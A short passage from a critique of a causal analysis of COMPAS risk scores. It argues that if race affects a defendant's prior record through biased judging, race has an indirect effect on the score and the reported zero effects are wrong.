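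They also acknowledge that another search algorithm could produce a different graph. Elsewhere, they illustrate their method with a graph in which race does affect a defendant's prior record, because biased judges may punish the same act more severely. If race also affects prior record in the COMPAS data, and the score depends on prior record, race has an indirect effect on the score and the zeros in the table are wrong.
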